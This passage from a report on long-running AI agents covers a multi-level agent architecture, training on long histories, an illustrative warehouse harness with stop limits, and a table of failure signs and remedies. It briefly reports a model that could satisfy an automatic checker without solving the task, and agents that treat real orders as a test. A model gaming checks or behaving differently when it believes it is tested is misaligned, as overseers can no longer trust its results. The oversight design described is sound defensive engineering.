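The Salesforce agent that spent ten days reproducing a machine-learning result combined most of these choices. In September 2026, Nijkamp and colleagues published its design, which they call an architecture of "levels, ticks and cascaded intelligence".

The system has seven levels, each working on its own time scale, from single tool calls lasting seconds to a goal lasting about a week. Each level keeps a file of limited length that summarises the level below. Levels pass instructions down and send summaries and warnings back up. The session that makes the main decisions, called the driver, may read at most forty lines of any log and has to delegate the rest.

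Each time the driver wakes, which is called a tick, it applies prewritten rules before deciding anything. After an interruption, it reads the latest checkpoint first, then the person's standing decisions, the plan and the open questions. If the agent's append-only journal is newer than the checkpoint, the driver goes by the journal. Ordinary software can skip a tick when nothing is due.

Cascaded intelligence means giving a task to the cheapest model that could plausibly do it and having a more capable model review the result. If the result fails review, the first model tries again with feedback. If it fails a second time, the task moves up one tier, and eventually to a person.

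The clock ran for eight of the ten days, so the 211 ticks came about 55 minutes apart. There were 25 escalations to the person and nine decisions that only the person could make. Routine workers handled 403 sessions, and stronger workers handled 35. A separate reviewer did 30 reviews, each without the conversation's history, and made seven critical findings. One was that a model could satisfy the automatic checker without solving the task.

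Close direction also seems to have helped. Three workers left to themselves had ended up with a training process that took 958 seconds per step. After the driver wrote six ranked hypotheses and sent a new instruction every half hour, a worker cut this to 180 seconds within one session.

The agent reproduced the published result, so the design can work for ten days on a measurable goal. The trial can't show which parts were necessary, because nobody repeated it without the levels, the reviewer or the resets. A distributor might get most of the benefit from a schedule, one state file and a reviewer.

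### Training a model for long sessions

A developer with access to the weights can also train the model to work with a long history. Froger and colleagues did this in November 2026 with a method they call sequential reinforcement learning. They started with the model Muse Glimmer-30B and personal-assistant tasks on a simulated phone.

1. They let the original model work through a sequence of tasks until its history exceeded about 100,000 tokens, then saved the whole session. Only about a quarter of the tasks in these histories had succeeded, so they contained plenty of mistakes.
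2. From each saved session, the model attempted the next six tasks in a row, in eight separate runs. The saved history stayed frozen, and training adjusted only the model's behaviour in the six new tasks.
3. Each task earned a reward for its own result and a smaller one for the results of later tasks in the same run.

If rᵢ is the reward for task i alone, the reward used in training was

Rᵢ = 0.85 rᵢ + 0.15 × (average of r over the later tasks)

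with the last task receiving only its own reward. Suppose the model finishes a task perfectly but leaves behind a script that misses some contacts, and later tasks average 0.2. The reward is 0.88. If it leaves a reliable script and later tasks average 0.8, the reward is 0.97.

Froger and colleagues then tested the models on the software tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, which were not part of the training. The table gives success rates as percentages.

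| Training | Fresh sessions | Persistent sessions | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 45.8 | 25.6 | 20.2 |
| Single tasks, no history | 46.3 | 24.4 | 21.9 |
| Single tasks after a long history | 47.6 | 41.3 | 6.3 |
| Six tasks, no earlier history | 47.6 | 36.9 | 10.7 |
| Six tasks after a long history | 48.0 | 42.0 | 6.0 |

Ordinary training on single tasks did not improve performance in persistent sessions. The third row shows that the long history accounts for nearly all the improvement, since adding the sequence of tasks narrowed the gap by only 0.3 points more. The sequence mainly reduced output tokens, by 21 to 41 per cent compared with training on single tasks after a history. The reward for later tasks made only a small difference. The fully trained model also ran more tests, averaging 2.7 testing turns per task in persistent sessions, compared with about 1.1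 for the original.

The result comes from one 30B model that started with an unusually large gap. GPT-5.4 lost only 0.2 points on the same tasks without this training, so a frontier model might gain much less from it. After training, the 30B model still had a gap of 6 points, similar to DeepSeek v4 Pro's.

### A design for the warehouse

The distributor can now put numbers on its own system. The figures here are illustrative, and a real operator would replace them with measurements.

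Between 20:00 and 06:00, about 12 events an hour need a decision, and each one wakes the agent immediately. The harness also wakes it every 30 minutes to look for changes that produced no message, such as a cancellation that appears only on the carrier's website. The tightest deadline is 04:30, by which the agent must replace a truck cancelled at 03:00. In the worst case, the agent notices the cancellation after 30 minutes, takes one minute to respond and waits 20 minutes for the manager, for a total of 51 minutes. If one scheduled wake fails, the total rises to 81 minutes, within the 90 available. With hourly wakes, the total would be 81 minutes if everything worked and 141 if one wake failed.

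The model wakes about 140 times a night, compared with 600 if the harness polled every minute. At each wake, the harness gives the model the current time, the time since the last wake and whether the system is live or a test.

Suppose the instructions and the state file take up 8,000 tokens, each wake adds 2,000, and the distributor's own tests show that accuracy declines when the context exceeds 60,000 tokens. After 25 wakes, or about an hour and three quarters, the context holds 58,000 tokens, and the harness resets it once the agent has finished the current order and saved its notes. With one model call per wake, the agent processes about 4.6 million tokens a night. Without resets, it would process about 21 million, and the context would reach 288,000 tokens by the end of the night.

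Each decision takes 30 seconds and the stock changes once every ten minutes, so about three of the night's 60 reservations will be based on an outdated count. The database therefore checks the order, the stock and the holds as part of every reservation. Each truck booking carries a unique marker, and the harness checks for it before retrying a booking.

Finally, the harness stops the run if the database refuses four or more reservations in a block of ten, if the run uses 10 million tokens (roughly twice the normal amount), or if it restarts three times in an hour. If the database normally refuses no more than 5 per cent of reservations, the first limit would be reached by chance about once in 160 nights. If a fault caused half of all reservations to fail, the same limit would catch it within the first ten about 83 per cent of the time.

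When the agent is stopped, the harness blocks reservations, bookings and outgoing messages but keeps recording events. It also phones the night manager with a list of the orders due at 06:00. Some orders may then ship late. The distributor should rehearse this on an ordinary night, because if the manager's phone is switched off, the warehouse is left with no agent and no manager.

### From warning sign to remedy

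In the table, "controlled" means that an experiment compared the remedy with an alternative, with the rest of the setup unchanged. "Practice" means that builders use the remedy or that it follows from the likely cause, without such a comparison. A controlled result may still come from small models or artificial tasks.

| Warning sign | Likely cause | Confirming test | Remedy | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
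| Breaks a rule soon after compaction | The summary dropped the rule | Replay the step with the rule restored | Put rules in the system message or pin them | Controlled (Chen) |
| New errors in unrelated work follow a first error | Self-conditioning | Replay with the old errors corrected and the length unchanged | Correct the files, then reset the context | Controlled for removing old errors from a running total; practice for agents |
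| Repeats one wrong figure | A false or outdated note | Compare the note with the database | Correct the note and query the live value | Practice |
| Redoes finished work | The summary or notes omit it | Replay with the missing record added | Keep structured records outside the context | Controlled for partial progress on 40 desktop tasks; practice for repeated work |
| Checks less, and results vary more | Reliance on old scripts and assumptions | Run the same tasks in fresh sessions | Train on long histories, or reset between tasks | Controlled for training, on one 30B model (Froger and colleagues); practice for the reset schedule |
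| Output stays the same while events change | A repetition loop | Send a copy one bounded request | Reset the context and wake on events | Practice |
| Talks about itself or turns poetic | Persona drift or an attractor state | Empty a copy's context but keep its files | Give it bounded tasks and a way to stop; use activation capping if the weights are available | Controlled for capping in conversations; practice for long runs |
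| Skips days or sleeps too long | The agent sets its own schedule | Compare the wake log with the required times | Let the harness own the schedule | Controlled on two browser tasks (Jin and colleagues), though schedules did worse at forecasting |
| Makes the right decision too late | Slow wakes or slow reasoning | Time each stage from event to effect | Wake on events; use prewritten code for fast responses | Controlled for code in games; practice for wake intervals, since waiting for a condition cut costs more than delays |
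| Promises goods that have already gone | An outdated observation | Compare the values at reading and at writing | Test the conditions inside the write | Controlled (Zheng and colleagues) |
| Books the same truck twice after a restart | A crash between acting and recording | Search the carrier's records for the marker | Durable execution with unique markers | Practice |
| Gets the date wrong or treats real orders as a test | Missing or outdated information in the context | Ask a copy for the date and whether the orders are real | State the time and the environment at every wake | Controlled for time limits in negotiations; practice for the rest |
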